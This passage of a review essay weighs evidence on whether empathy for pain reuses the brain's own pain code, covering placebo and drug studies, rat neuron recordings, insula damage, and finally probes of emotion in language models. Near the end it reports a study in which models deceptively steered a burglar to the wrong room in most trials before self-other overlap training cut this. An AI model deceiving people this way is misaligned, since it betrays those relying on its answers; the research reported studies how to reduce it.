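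Everyone in this experiment had heard the same story about the pills, so a belief that the painkiller makes all shocks milder can't by itself explain why the two groups rated the woman's pain differently.

### Explanations that need no shared code

Participants could instead have judged the woman's pain by their own. They couldn't feel her shocks, but they had just felt similar ones. If the placebo made their own shocks seem mild, they may have assumed that hers were mild too, and so been less upset. Naltrexone would then have restored their own pain and raised their estimate of hers. They might have done this despite knowing that she had taken no painkiller, because people often judge others by themselves even when they know better. Rütgen and colleagues accept that naltrexone may have affected empathy only indirectly, by changing what participants felt themselves. On this account, empathy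 depends on one's own pain because people use it as evidence about someone else's, which fits the inferential view of empathy at least as well as simulation.

Rütgen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate waiting for pain from pain itself in their brain results, a problem shared by several of the pattern studies. A red arrow announced a painful shock and a green arrow a harmless one, whoever was about to receive it. The analysis covered the period from the arrow to one second after the shock began, which averaged about six and a half seconds and included half a second of shock. If the placebo made red arrows less alarming, it would have reduced the response on both people's trials.

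The placebo may also have reduced anxiety. The researchers subtracted the harmless trials from the painful ones, which removes any general lowering of ratings. But it may not remove an effect on anxiety, because people are presumably most anxious when they expect a strong shock. A drug that acts directly on the brain can also affect more than pain, because it reaches many circuits at once. Silencing one small region, as researchers have done with the cingulate in rats, is much more selective.

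Excluding some participants may also have affected the comparison. Rütgen's team removed ten people from the placebo group because the pill did not seem to have worked on them, but applied no such test to the control group. Removing people from only one group can undo the benefit of random assignment. *To respond or not to respond* (Hartmann, Banwinkler and colleagues, 2023) compares 181 placebo responders with 56 non-responders from four Vienna studies. Responders reported more helpful behaviour and fewer psychopathic traits, so removing non-responders should have left a slightly more empathic placebo group and biased the comparison against the reported result. But the exclusions also left people who readily believed the experimenters' story, and they may have been more inclined to give the ratings they thought the experimenters wanted.

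### A placebo for one hand

A placebo that works on only one hand addresses several of these problems, because how calm or eager to please someone is should not depend on which hand they are looking at.

Hartmann, Rütgen and colleagues (2021), in *Another's pain in my brain*, rubbed a fake anaesthetic gel on participants' right hands and used their left hands as a comparison. To test whether empathy involves the sensory side of pain, they showed participants pictures of the other person's hands as well as her face. If observers reuse the sensory code for pain in their own right hand, numbing that hand should reduce their response to pain in someone else's right hand.

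The gel clearly reduced pain in the participants' own right hands, but it did not detectably change their ratings or brain activity in response to pain in the other person's right and left hands. The sample of 45 gave the study a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.40), but not a small one. The researchers kept only people on whom the gel worked, excluding 20 of the 78 they recruited, so a weak placebo doesn't explain the result.

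This is good evidence against sensory sharing, and it agrees with Sun's finding that imagining pain in a body part does not reproduce the brain pattern for feeling it there. It also raises a problem for the claim about affective sharing, because Hartmann's team had predicted that pain in the other person's right hand would seem less unpleasant and produce less activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate, and neither happened.

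A defender could reply that unpleasantness has no location, so relief in one hand might reduce empathy for pain anywhere in the body. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a companion paper by Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), also found no effect specific to one hand, but an exploratory analysis suggested that the placebo had lowered empathy for both hands. Such a general reduction is compatible with an affective code that has no body map, but equally with participants being calmer or eager to please, which comparing the two hands controls for.

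*Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (2020), a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula during empathy for pain, which is some evidence that empathy has a sensory component. But the posterior insula is not exclusively sensory, and a general reduction there would not show that observers share the location of someone's pain.

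### Touch, paracetamol and positive feelings

If empathy for pain depends on a process particular to pain, a painkiller should have less effect on empathy for other experiences. In *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021) compared pain with touch. A placebo painkiller reduced activity in the insula on both sides of the brain for both, but it reduced midcingulate activity only for pain, whether felt or observed. The researchers take this as support for an opioid mechanism specific to pain.

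The insula result fits pattern studies, which found that much of the anterior insula's response to pain is common to other unpleasant events. The midcingulate result is more interesting, but it needs a comparison with touch that is as intense and unpleasant as the pain, because a placebo can't reduce a weak response to touch by much.

Real painkillers have produced similar results. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* (Tully and Petrinovic, 2016) discusses a 2016 experiment by Mischkowski, Crocker and Way. In it, paracetamol (acetaminophen) reduced empathy for other people's physical pain and for their social pain, such as rejection.

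Three years later, *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) made this harder to interpret as evidence about pain. Participants took 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo without knowing which, and the drug also reduced empathy for other people's positive feelings. Paracetamol therefore probably dulls emotion in general, which could explain its effect on empathy for pain even if pain and empathy for pain share no code specific to pain.

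### A partial replication in Rome

Braunstein and colleagues note that the placebo studies of empathy they build on all come from their own laboratory and still need independent replication. A group in Rome has run a close equivalent of those studies.

Vecchio and De Pascalis (2021), in *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, tested 63 students both with and without a fake painkiller. The pill made their own shocks less painful and less unpleasant. It did not change how painful they thought another person's shocks were, even among the half who got the most relief. Their ratings of unpleasantness on the other person's trials fell by a small but significant amount. De Pascalis and Vecchio (2022) report the same pattern in *The influence of EEG oscillations, heart rate variability changes, and personality*, with only a slight decrease in unpleasantness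 for the other person.

The results from Rome are also evidence against the yardstick explanation. If participants had simply judged the other person's pain by their own, their estimates of her pain should have fallen, but they didn't. Something else must explain the drop in unpleasantness among these participants. It may be anxiety, since changes in anxiety were related to changes in how unpleasant participants found their own shocks, or it may be a shared affective process.

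### Naltrexone without expectations

Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm tried to remove expectations altogether in their 2026 experiment. They told participants that the pills would improve the signal from the scanner and did not mention pain. Each person took naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, at least a week apart, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was given in which session. Naltrexone blocks the effects of the body's own opioids, which dampen pain, so it should have increased both the participants' pain and their empathy.

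In the 35 people with usable data, naltrexone instead reduced ratings of their own pain (d = −0.43) and of how unpleasant it was to witness the other person's pain (d = −0.36). Ratings of the other person's pain also fell, but not significantly (d = −0.21). A problem with the scanner's timing made the brain data unusable.

In the table comparing the four experiments, a minus sign means the treatment lowered the rating. The Rome figures are calculated from the published test statistics. The top two rows compare different groups of people and the bottom two compare the same people on different occasions, so effect sizes are not strictly comparable between the two pairs.

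| Treatment | Own pain | Other person's pain | Unpleasantness on the other's trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo painkiller, Vienna | −0.79 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Naltrexone after a placebo painkiller, Vienna | +0.62 | +0.70 | +0.63 |
| Placebo painkiller, Rome | −0.58 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Naltrexone alone, Vienna | −0.43 | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |

Participants' own pain and the unpleasantness they felt at another person's pain changed in the same direction every time, even when naltrexone had the opposite effect to the one the researchers expected. This is the best argument for a link between the two. Participants' judgements of how much the other person was hurting followed changes in their own pain less reliably.

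The naltrexone result is statistically fragile, though. The team had planned one-sided tests for an increase but found a decrease, so the fair p-values are the two-sided ones, 0.016 for own pain and 0.043 for unpleasantness. After correction for the three comparisons, only the result for own pain would have remained significant, and only just. The drug had no detectable effect on how long people could keep a hand in cold water, perhaps because they took that test only 45 minutes after the pill.

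The unexpected direction of the effect also weakens the case for an opioid mechanism. Earlier studies of naltrexone without a placebo painkiller found more pain, less pain or no change, for unknown reasons. If either a rise or a fall in both ratings would have counted as support, the experiment was a weaker test than one with a firm prediction. The drug may have lowered both ratings by making people drowsy or a little less responsive. Braunstein and colleagues argue that this would also have lowered ratings of the other person's pain. But those ratings did fall somewhat, and the data don't establish that they fell less than ratings of own pain did (p = 0.077).

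Braunstein's team also ran an exploratory mediation analysis, which tests whether the change in one measure statistically accounts for the change in another. Changes in participants' own pain accounted for naltrexone's effects on both empathy ratings, and no significant direct effect remained. This fits with own pain causing the change in empathy, but the analysis could give much the same result if a person who was tired in one session rated everything lower that day.

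Ratings of unpleasantness seem to change easily in general. Braunstein and colleagues report that studies of psilocybin, LSD, MDMA and alcohol also found effects on emotional empathy and, with one exception, none on judgements of what others feel. These drugs act on the brain in quite different ways, so a change in unpleasantness ratings after naltrexone is weak evidence for a process specific to pain.

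Not all of naltrexone's effects are clearly emotional, either. In another double-blind experiment from Lamm's laboratory, Zhao, Rütgen and colleagues gave 42 people naltrexone and a placebo in separate sessions. Their paper, *Pharmacological fMRI provides evidence for opioidergic modulation of discrimination of facial pain expressions*, concludes that the drug made people less sensitive to pain in other people's faces. Braunstein's team originally recruited the same number of people and used the same design, so these may well be the same volunteers. If they are, the drug impaired their ability to recognise another person's pain without significantly changing their ratings of it.

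### What a placebo changes in the brain

All the placebo studies rely on the assumption that a placebo changes the processes that make up pain. A placebo clearly changes what people report, but the largest imaging study of this effect suggests that it leaves much of the brain's pain response unchanged.

In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2023) analysed scans from 392 people who felt painful heat and pressure with and without a fake painkilling cream. The cream lowered pain ratings by nearly a third for both kinds of pain, but did not change the response of the NPS, the signature for first-hand pain. The NPS data were 23 times as likely if the cream had no effect as if it had one for heat, and 28 times as likely for pressure. An earlier analysis of 603 people from 20 studies found a very small reduction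 in the NPS response (d = 0.08, against 0.66 for the pain ratings).

A second signature did fall. It was trained to predict the part of people's pain ratings that neither stimulus strength nor the NPS could explain, and it draws on regions involved in motivation and in judging how good or bad things are. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that placebos mostly change the emotional and cognitive side of pain, not the processing of signals from injured tissue.

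The Vienna results could then be correct without being evidence about the code that the NPS measures. Krishnan's team found that the NPS didn't respond to the severity of other people's injuries. The two findings are compatible if placebos reduce a different part of pain, such as how much it matters to the person, and that part also contributes to empathy. The regions behind the second signature make it seem unlikely that this part is specific to pain.

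The two sets of results disagree about the midcingulate. Rütgen's team found less activity there after a placebo, as earlier meta-analyses had. In Botvinik-Nezer's much larger sample, the cream had no effect on midcingulate activity during heat, and activity during pressure was higher with the cream. But activity was slightly lower while people waited for the pressure (p = 0.047). Rütgen's analysis mostly covered time spent waiting, so it may have picked up a change in anticipation rather than in the response to pain. This explanation is speculative, since the studies also used different kinds of pain and different ways of inducing the placebo effect.

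A real opioid would be better than a placebo for testing whether empathy depends on the pain code. Remifentanil, for example, does reduce the NPS response. If it left people's responses to others' pain unchanged, that would be strong evidence against empathy sharing the part of the pain code that the NPS measures. A reduction in those responses would be harder to interpret, because opioids also affect mood and alertness.

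### From another's pain to one's own

If seeing someone in pain activates the observer's own pain code, it should also make a shock hurt more, and by a larger amount than an equally upsetting sight without pain does. Alternatively, anything unpleasant may put people on the defensive and make them more sensitive to a threat.

Khatibi, Roy and colleagues (2022) compared these predictions in *Brain responses to the vicarious facilitation of pain by facial expressions*. They showed 21 people one-second videos of pained, fearful and neutral faces, and followed some of the videos with a painful shock near the ankle. They also recorded the spinal reflex that pulls the leg away from a painful stimulus.

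The shocks hurt most after fearful faces, with an average rating of 41.1 out of 100, compared with 39.0 after pained faces and 37.9 after neutral ones. The difference between fearful and pained faces was significant, while the difference between pained and neutral faces fell just short of significance. The reflex was stronger after fearful and pained faces than after neutral ones, with no significant difference between fearful and pained faces.

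These effects are small, but they favour a general defensive reaction over a shared pain code. If the code were shared, pained faces should have had the greater influence, but they had less. The comparison may have slightly understated the influence of pained faces, because the researchers chose milder expressions of pain to match the two kinds of face for arousal. Stronger expressions might have made the shocks hurt more, but they would also have been more arousing.

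However, activity in the left insula was more closely linked to activity in the midcingulate when a shock followed a pained face than when it followed a fearful face. Khatibi and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect overlapping networks for pain in oneself and in others. The result suggests that the brain responds differently to the two expressions, but people's own pain was no worse after seeing pain than after seeing fear.

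## Recordings from neurons, brain damage and people born without pain

Electrodes inside the brain can show whether a single neuron responds both to a person's own pain and to someone else's, which brain scans can't. Doctors rarely have a medical reason to put electrodes in a person's brain, so most of these recordings come from rats and mice. Other researchers have studied people who lack part of the pain system, either because of brain damage or because they were born unable to feel pain.

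### One neuron in the human cingulate

Hutchison, Davis and Lozano (1999), in *Pain-related neurons in the human cingulate cortex*, reported single neurons in the anterior cingulate that responded selectively to painful heat and painful mechanical stimulation. This was the first direct evidence of pain-sensitive neurons in the human cortex. One neuron also fired faster when the patient saw a pinprick to a finger. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, could still cite only this one human neuron that responded to both felt and observed pain.

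Later accounts overstated the finding. A 2007 review, *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, describes "pain-related neurons", in the plural, that responded both to heat on the patient and to the sight of the same heat on someone else. Researchers have since often invoked mirror neurons without recording from them. Cascella, Manchiaro and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror Neurons and Pain*, reviewed 21 human studies, mostly of therapies in which patients watch a limb in a mirror to relieve pain. In most of these studies, the researchers did not measure mirror neurons but inferred their involvement from changes in behaviour or symptoms.

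One cell shows that such neurons can exist, but not how common they are or what they represent. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* describes a neuron near the secondary somatosensory cortex that fired more the hotter a painful stimulus on the face became, and did not respond to a variety of mechanical stimuli. The neuron also responded vigorously to the sight of something approaching the face, especially something new or threatening, so it did not respond only to painful heat. A needle moving towards a finger is a similar sight, so the human cingulate neuron might have been responding to a threat.

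### Rats that see other rats get shocks

Carrillo's team, at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, implanted electrodes in the cingulate of 17 rats. Each rat sat near another rat that got strong or weak shocks to its feet. On control trials, the current went to a grid beside the second rat and hurt neither rat.

The researchers tested the first rat's response to its own pain with a heat laser on its paws or tail, because shocks would have interfered with the recording. They also played a tone that the rat had learned to fear two or three weeks earlier, when the tone was paired with shocks to the rat's own feet. A neuron that responded to anything alarming should have responded to both the tone and the laser.

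The researchers could follow 84 neurons through all three sessions. Of these, 59 responded to the other rat's shocks, and the table shows what else those 59 responded to.

| Also responded to | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Own pain from the laser, but not the tone | 25 |
| The tone, but not the laser | 11 |
| Both | 3 |
| Neither | 20 |

Twenty-eight neurons, a third of those recorded, responded to both the rat's own pain and another rat's. This is a much larger share than in the brain's motor areas, where about 10% of cells respond to both one's own actions and others'. Of the 28 neurons, 23 fired significantly more for the laser than for the tone.

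This is the most direct evidence that some of the same neurons respond to felt and observed pain, but it is less clear that they form a special population. Carrillo and colleagues compared their counts with the three or so false positives that their statistical test would produce. However, many cingulate neurons respond to many things. If the neurons that responded to the laser had been scattered at random among the 84, about 20 to 30 of the 59 would have responded to it, depending on how many of the other responsive neurons did. The observed 28 may therefore be about what one would expect if a neuron's response to another rat's shocks were unrelated to its response to the rat's own pain.

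The comparison with the tone has its own problems. The tone session came a day after the others, so some neurons may have drifted away from the electrodes overnight. The tone also warned of something to come, while the laser hurt immediately. The researchers say a proper test would need many more events, including painless ones as striking as the painful ones. *Distinct calcium responses distinguish itch- and pain-associated neurons* (Lee and Ko, 2026) made a closer comparison in mice, between pain and itch, which is also an unpleasant feeling in the body. Separate groups of cingulate neurons responded to itch and to pain, and the two groups' activity differed in more than strength. So some cingulate neurons seem fairly selective among unpleasant events, although the mice were not observing another animal's pain.

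In Carrillo's rats, neurons of different types were mixed along the whole stretch of cingulate that the electrodes covered, which would make a brain scan misleading. The electrodes also recorded the combined firing of all the neurons within about 0.2 millimetres. Of 313 responsive recording sites, 33 responded to all three events, compared with 3 of 73 responsive neurons. The overall difference between sites and single neurons was not quite significant, but a voxel would combine signals from far more cells than a recording site does.

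### Decoding one rat's pain from another's

The team then ran a version of cross-prediction on the number of times each neuron fired. They used 69 neurons to train a predictor of how strong the other rat's shocks were, then tested it on the rat's own pain from a laser. Predicted and actual intensity correlated at 0.66. A predictor trained on the laser trials worked on new laser trials (0.59) but not on the other rat's shocks (0.13, not significant).

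The method selects as few neurons as it can. When it was trained on the other rat's shocks, it selected seven neurons, which also carried information about the laser. When it was trained on the laser, it selected four, which carried no information about the other rat's shocks. The neurons that signalled a rat's own pain most clearly were therefore not the ones that responded to another's. If animals understood another's pain by running their own pain system, one might expect the same neurons to do both.

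When the researchers used only the 11 neurons that had already responded significantly to both events, prediction worked in both directions, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.60. They take this as confirmation that a group of neurons uses one code for both. But they had selected neurons that fired more in both painful conditions, so a predictor that did little more than add up their firing would also have worked in both directions. The 69 neurons also came from different rats, so no single brain contained the code that the predictor used.

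The laser test was also easier than "intensity" implies, because on the rat's own trials the predictor was separating pain from no pain. The weaker laser beam caused no visible pain reaction, and the predictor did not reliably distinguish it from a beam that missed the rat. The team did not report testing the predictor on the feared tone, the obvious way to check whether it was detecting pain or alarm.

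### Silencing the cingulate

Recordings can't show whether the activity affects behavior, so in a second experiment Carrillo's team injected the cingulate with either muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, or salt water. They measured how much the rats froze, as rodents do when they sense danger and can't escape. Rats with a silenced cingulate froze much less than the salt water group when another rat got shocks, but just as much when they heard the feared tone.

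The groups were small (six and eight rats) because the team had to exclude more than half of the animals, mostly for surgical problems, but the difference was large. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* (2023), a review by two of Carrillo's co-authors, Keysers and Gazzola, reports that other laboratories have reduced the same kind of freezing in mice by inhibiting this region. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which rodents chose between two rewarded actions, one of which also hurt another animal. Rodents whose cingulate was silenced were less sensitive to the harm.

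So the cingulate is necessary for a normal reaction to another animal's distress. But we can't tell whether that reaction relies on the code for the animal's own pain, because muscimol silences every neuron it reaches, not just those that respond to both the animal's own pain and another's distress. Carrillo's team also did not test how rats reacted to the laser with the cingulate silenced, so we don't know whether their own pain changed too.

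### Pain or danger

Keysers and Gazzola think that rodents react to others' distress mainly to protect themselves. A squeak means that another rat has met a threat, so a rat that hears it benefits from preparing for danger. In one experiment they describe, researchers reactivated neurons that had been active while an animal observed shocks, and the animal defended itself even though it was now alone. When rodents can hide or flee from others' distress, they often do so instead of freezing, and hiding or fleeing doesn't help the distressed animal.

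This doesn't rule out a shared pain code, because a rat might prepare for danger by reactivating its own pain neurons. But those neurons would then represent the possibility that it is about to be hurt, rather than the other rat's pain. Carrillo and colleagues suggest varying how safe the observer is. If the neurons respond less when the rat has good reason to feel safe, they probably track its own risk. The existing data are slight evidence against this, because the rats in the recording experiment froze unusually little, perhaps because the setting no longer reminded them of their own shocks, yet their neurons still responded strongly.

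Keysers and Gazzola also call the behaviour emotional contagion rather than empathy, because empathy requires knowing that the distress belongs to someone else. A rat can become afraid when it hears a squeak without knowing which animal made it. In other experiments, rodents given a choice between a distressed animal and a calm one approach the distressed one, so they can at least tell the two apart.

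The response seems to depend on experience. Rats show robust distress at another's shocks only if they have been shocked themselves, so Carrillo's team shocked them in advance. The researchers propose that a rat in pain hears itself squeak and jump, which links squeaks to its pain neurons so that squeaks can later activate them. The squeak would then be a learned signal of pain, rather like the arrows and lightning bolts in the human experiments. But it can't be only a learned alarm, because most of the neurons that responded to both rats' pain did not respond to the tone, which had been paired with the same shocks.

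Since then, Ramesh, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity*, have studied how the thalamus contributes to activity in the mouse cingulate when one mouse sees another in danger. *Social Exclusion Amplifies Behavioral Responses to Physical Pain via Insular Neuromodulation* (2025) is more relevant to shared coding. It reports that in the rodent insula, individual cells' responses to social exclusion did not overlap with their responses to physical pain. Separate cells like these could produce the overlap seen in human brain scans, where rejection and pain activated the same regions. Neither study compares responses to an animal's own pain and to another's in the same neurons, so Carrillo's remains the main study to do so.

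### Electrodes in the human insula

Carrillo's laboratory has also recorded from the human insula. In *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*, Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022) studied seven people who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. The patients watched two-second videos of a woman in pain and rated how much it hurt her. Half of the videos showed only her face as she got an electric shock, and the rest showed only her hand as a belt slapped it.

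The researchers focused on fast electrical activity, between 20 and 190 cycles per second, which follows the firing of nearby neurons more closely than fMRI does. At 27 of 85 recording sites in the insula, this activity increased with the pain the patient saw in the woman. Three patients also had wires fine enough to record single neurons. Eight of the 28 probable neurons fired more as the rating rose. Three did so only for the hand, three only for the face and two for both.

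Soyman and colleagues found that neurons in the insula itself fire in proportion to someone else's pain. This answers one of the doubts about fMRI, that the insula might look active only because of input from other regions. The experiment provides no evidence about shared coding, because none of the patients received a painful stimulus.

In Soyman's patients, insula activity was about the same for the two lowest levels of another person's pain, then rose for moderate pain and again for severe pain. The insula therefore carries information about how badly someone else is hurt, at least when people see the injury happen. This means that an equal insula response to mild and severe injuries does not explain why the NPS failed to track the severity of other people's injuries in the imaging studies. Another possible explanation is that the insula codes this severity in a pattern that the NPS does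 not measure.

The researchers had good evidence that ten sites tracked only the hand, six only the face, and five both. A predictor trained on the hand videos also worked on the face videos, and vice versa, until the team removed the five sites that tracked both. If a common code for two views of the same woman's pain depends on so few sites, a code common to her pain and the observer's own could easily be as sparse, and a scanner could easily miss it.

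Soyman's team do not claim that the activity is specific to pain. It followed the belt's motion when the belt hit the hand but not when the belt was being lifted, so it was more than a response to movement. But the patients did not see hands being caressed or faces showing disgust or fear, so the activity might follow the intensity of any strong emotion.

### Damage to the insula

A recording shows that a brain region responds to others' pain, and damage to that region can show whether people need it to judge that pain. Xiaosi Gu and colleagues (2012) tested this with photographs of people in pain. According to Mount Sinai's announcement, *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy*, they studied three patients who had lost part of the anterior insula when surgeons removed a tumour, nine with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 14 healthy people.

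The patients with insula damage were slower and less accurate at telling painful scenes from harmless ones. Painful scenes also usually interfere with people's performance on an unrelated task, which is a sign of involuntary attention to pain, but these patients showed no such interference. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate had neither problem.

With only three patients, one unusual person could account for much of the deficit. The deficit may also be much broader than pain. *Anterior insular cortex plays a critical role in interoceptive attention* reports that people with damage to the same region are worse at judging the rhythm of their own breathing. Someone who has trouble noticing what is happening in their body may react less to any upsetting picture. That would fit a simulation account, in which observers consult their own bodily reactions, but those reactions need not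 be related to pain.

If the insula holds a code common to a person's own pain and empathy for other people's, damage to it should affect both, so evidence about the patients' own pain is needed too. In other groups of patients, the effect on their own pain is inconsistent. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that in several studies, people with damage on one side needed a stronger stimulus before they felt pain, while in others, patients had become more sensitive to pain. Damage further back, in the posterior insula and the cortex beside it, can even cause pain. The patient described in the paper had lost most of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides but was still aware of how unpleasant his pain was.

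These cases suggest that the anterior insula may matter more for recognising others' pain than for feeling one's own. I would not rely much on the comparison, because it is between three people with tumours and other patients who had different injuries and took different tests. A better experiment would test both abilities in the same patients and check whether those with a greater loss of one also had a greater loss of the other.

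Gu's results for the cingulate also seem to contradict the rat experiments, in which silencing the region greatly reduced the reaction to another's pain. But the rats reacted by freezing in fear, whereas the patients judged photographs, which a person can probably do by recognising knives and fingers. The patients may also have had months or years to adapt to their injury, while muscimol acts too quickly for a rat to adjust.

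### People born unable to feel pain

A few people never feel pain from injuries, usually because of an inherited fault in the nerves that carry pain signals. If people understand others' pain by drawing on their own experience of pain, those who have never felt it should find this difficult.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, found that people born without pain rated the pain in written descriptions of painful situations much as other people did. They were also about as likely to see pain in a facial expression. But when they watched videos of accidents and could not see or hear the victim's reaction, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings than other people and found the videos less upsetting. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, a relationship that did not appear in the comparison group.

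The videos give some support to the simulation account. On this view, the patients evidently knew, in words, that such injuries hurt, but seeing the accident did not give them the jolt that it gives other people. The other explanation, which the placebo experiments also raised, is that they had no pain of their own to compare the injuries with. People can learn from conversation that burns are very painful, but judging how much a particular knock on the elbow hurts is harder for someone who has never felt one hurt.

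Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron (2009) then scanned people with this condition in *Can we share a pain we never felt?*. The patients' anterior insula and midcingulate responded normally to pictures of injuries and pained faces. But in the patients, and not in the comparison group, higher empathy scores went with stronger responses to injured body parts in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and to pained faces in the posterior cingulate. Both regions are often active when people think about themselves or others, so the more empathic patients may have been working out what the person in the picture felt.

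The normal response in the insula and midcingulate doesn't fit easily with the usual interpretation of the overlap, because the two regions most often cited as evidence of shared pain were active in people who had never felt pain. Reduced activity there also doesn't seem to explain why these patients underrated the pain of accidents. But the condition is so rare that the groups were necessarily small, and a moderate reduction could have gone unnoticed.

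The brain could still have a shared code for pain if the code doesn't require experience of pain. In people born without pain, the fault is usually in the nerves, so the brain's pain system might be largely intact and able to respond to the sight of an injury without ever having received a pain signal. Salomons's finding that such people have "pain matrix" responses to stimuli on their own skin is compatible with this. But the proposal doesn't fit well with the explanation of the rat neurons, in which an animal has to be hurt to learn the link between another's squeak and its own pain. People who have never felt pain should not have formed that link. They have been frightened, startled and upset, however, so if the insula and midcingulate respond to the fear, surprise and distress of seeing an accident, we would expect these people to have a normal response.

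## What a claim of shared self–other coding in a language model would have to show

Language models produce text in which an AI assistant appears to have feelings, and they also process what users write about their own feelings. Researchers can examine a model's internals to test whether it represents both in the same way, much as neuroscientists have tested whether the insula represents a person's own pain and other people's pain in the same way. Brain studies show which results are easy to misread, though they can't answer the question for a language model.

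A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results to get a single score, as they do with voxels. A set of weights defines a direction, and a direction used to detect a property such as fear is a simple kind of probe. Researchers can also steer the model, which means adding a direction to its activations as it generates text, and see how the text changes.

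### Separate directions for two speakers

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, is a good test case. The researchers looked for representations of 171 emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

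To test whether a model treats its own side of a conversation differently from the other side, which stories about one character can't show, the team generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a randomly chosen emotion. For each emotion, they calculated four directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

The direction for the assistant's fear while the assistant was speaking closely resembled the direction for the person's fear while the person was speaking. The directions for the fear of whoever was not speaking also resembled each other. But the directions for the speaker's fear were nearly at right angles to those for the other party's fear, with a cosine similarity close to 0, where 1 means identical directions. The same pattern appeared when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the model seems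 to reuse both sets of directions for any pair of speakers.

Whether this counts as shared coding depends on what "self" means. If the self is the assistant and the other is the user, the model uses a shared code, because the same direction represents the fear of whichever one is speaking. If the self is whoever is speaking at the moment, the model uses distinct codes for self and other. Sofroniew and colleagues do not frame their result as a choice between these definitions.

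### The same arrangement in different directions

The team also measured how similar each emotion's direction was to every other emotion's, separately for the present speaker and the other speaker. The two tables of similarities were very alike. An example with four activations and invented numbers shows how this can happen even when the two speakers' directions are at right angles to each other.

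| Emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 1) |
| Anxiety | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 2) |
| Joy | (−2, −2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2, −2) |

For each speaker, fear has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with anxiety and −0.95 with joy, so the two tables of cosine similarities match perfectly. But a probe that uses the present speaker's fear vector as its weights scores 5 on that speaker's fear and 0 on the other speaker's, because the two vectors are at right angles. The right angle is evidence that the two speakers' emotions have distinct codes, while the matching tables are evidence only that the emotions relate to one another in similar ways for both speakers.

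Similar structure is weak evidence that a model reuses anything. Sofroniew and colleagues are not surprised by this arrangement of emotions, since the emotion words alone might produce something like it. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) looked for the same arrangement in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main axis along which the emotions differed followed human ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation for Claude was 0.81. The three models come from different developers and share no activations, yet the emotions are arranged in much the same way in each. van der Ben and colleagues also found that two layers of one model can have a similar overall arrangement without using the same direction for valence.

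### Overlap as a training target

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues took the idea for an earlier project, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), directly from research on empathy. They cited mirror neurons and the greater self–other overlap in the anterior insula of unusually altruistic people. They reasoned that a model would deceive others less if it represented itself and others more similarly.

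The researchers fed models pairs of prompts that were identical except for the person. In one, "you" plan to steal something and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and "you" have to suggest a room to Bob. Training reduced the mean squared distance between the activations for the two prompts at one layer. They then tested whether the models would send a burglar to the wrong room. The share of deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 100% to 9% and 3% in two larger models. But in a treasure-hunt version of the problem, the smallest model still deceived almost every time, while the larger models stopped completely.

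Those results concern honesty in a few similar scenarios and don't establish a shared code for emotions. The distance between activations is the nearest counterpart of overlapping activity in the brain, although it is more detailed because it compares every number instead of an average. Like overlap, it does not identify what information the two prompts have in common. If a layer carried no information about emotion, "I am afraid" and "Bob is afraid" would produce similar activations there, but so would "I am afraid" and "I am happy". A more useful test would be whether the activations for "I am afraid" are closer to those for "Bob is afraid" than to those for "Bob is happy".

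The distance also depends on the size of the activations. In the largest model, it fell from 0.593 to 0.315 across one type of layer. Shrinking every activation by 27% would produce the same drop without changing their directions. There is no evidence that this happened, but the distance alone can't rule it out.

### Seven tests

The brain studies suggest seven requirements for a claim that a model uses a shared code for its own and others' emotions. The list extrapolates from those studies, and none of the papers on language models proposes it.

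1. Researchers define what counts as "self" before they compare anything.
2. Probes read the emotion accurately in the self condition and in the other condition.
3. Probes trained on either condition work on the other, nearly as well as probes trained there.
4. Emotion words, topic, valence and arousal do not explain the transfer.
5. The result holds with new wording and in new tasks.
6. Changing the representation in one condition affects the other condition more than a random change of the same size does.
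7. The model can still tell whose emotion it is.

### What counts as the self

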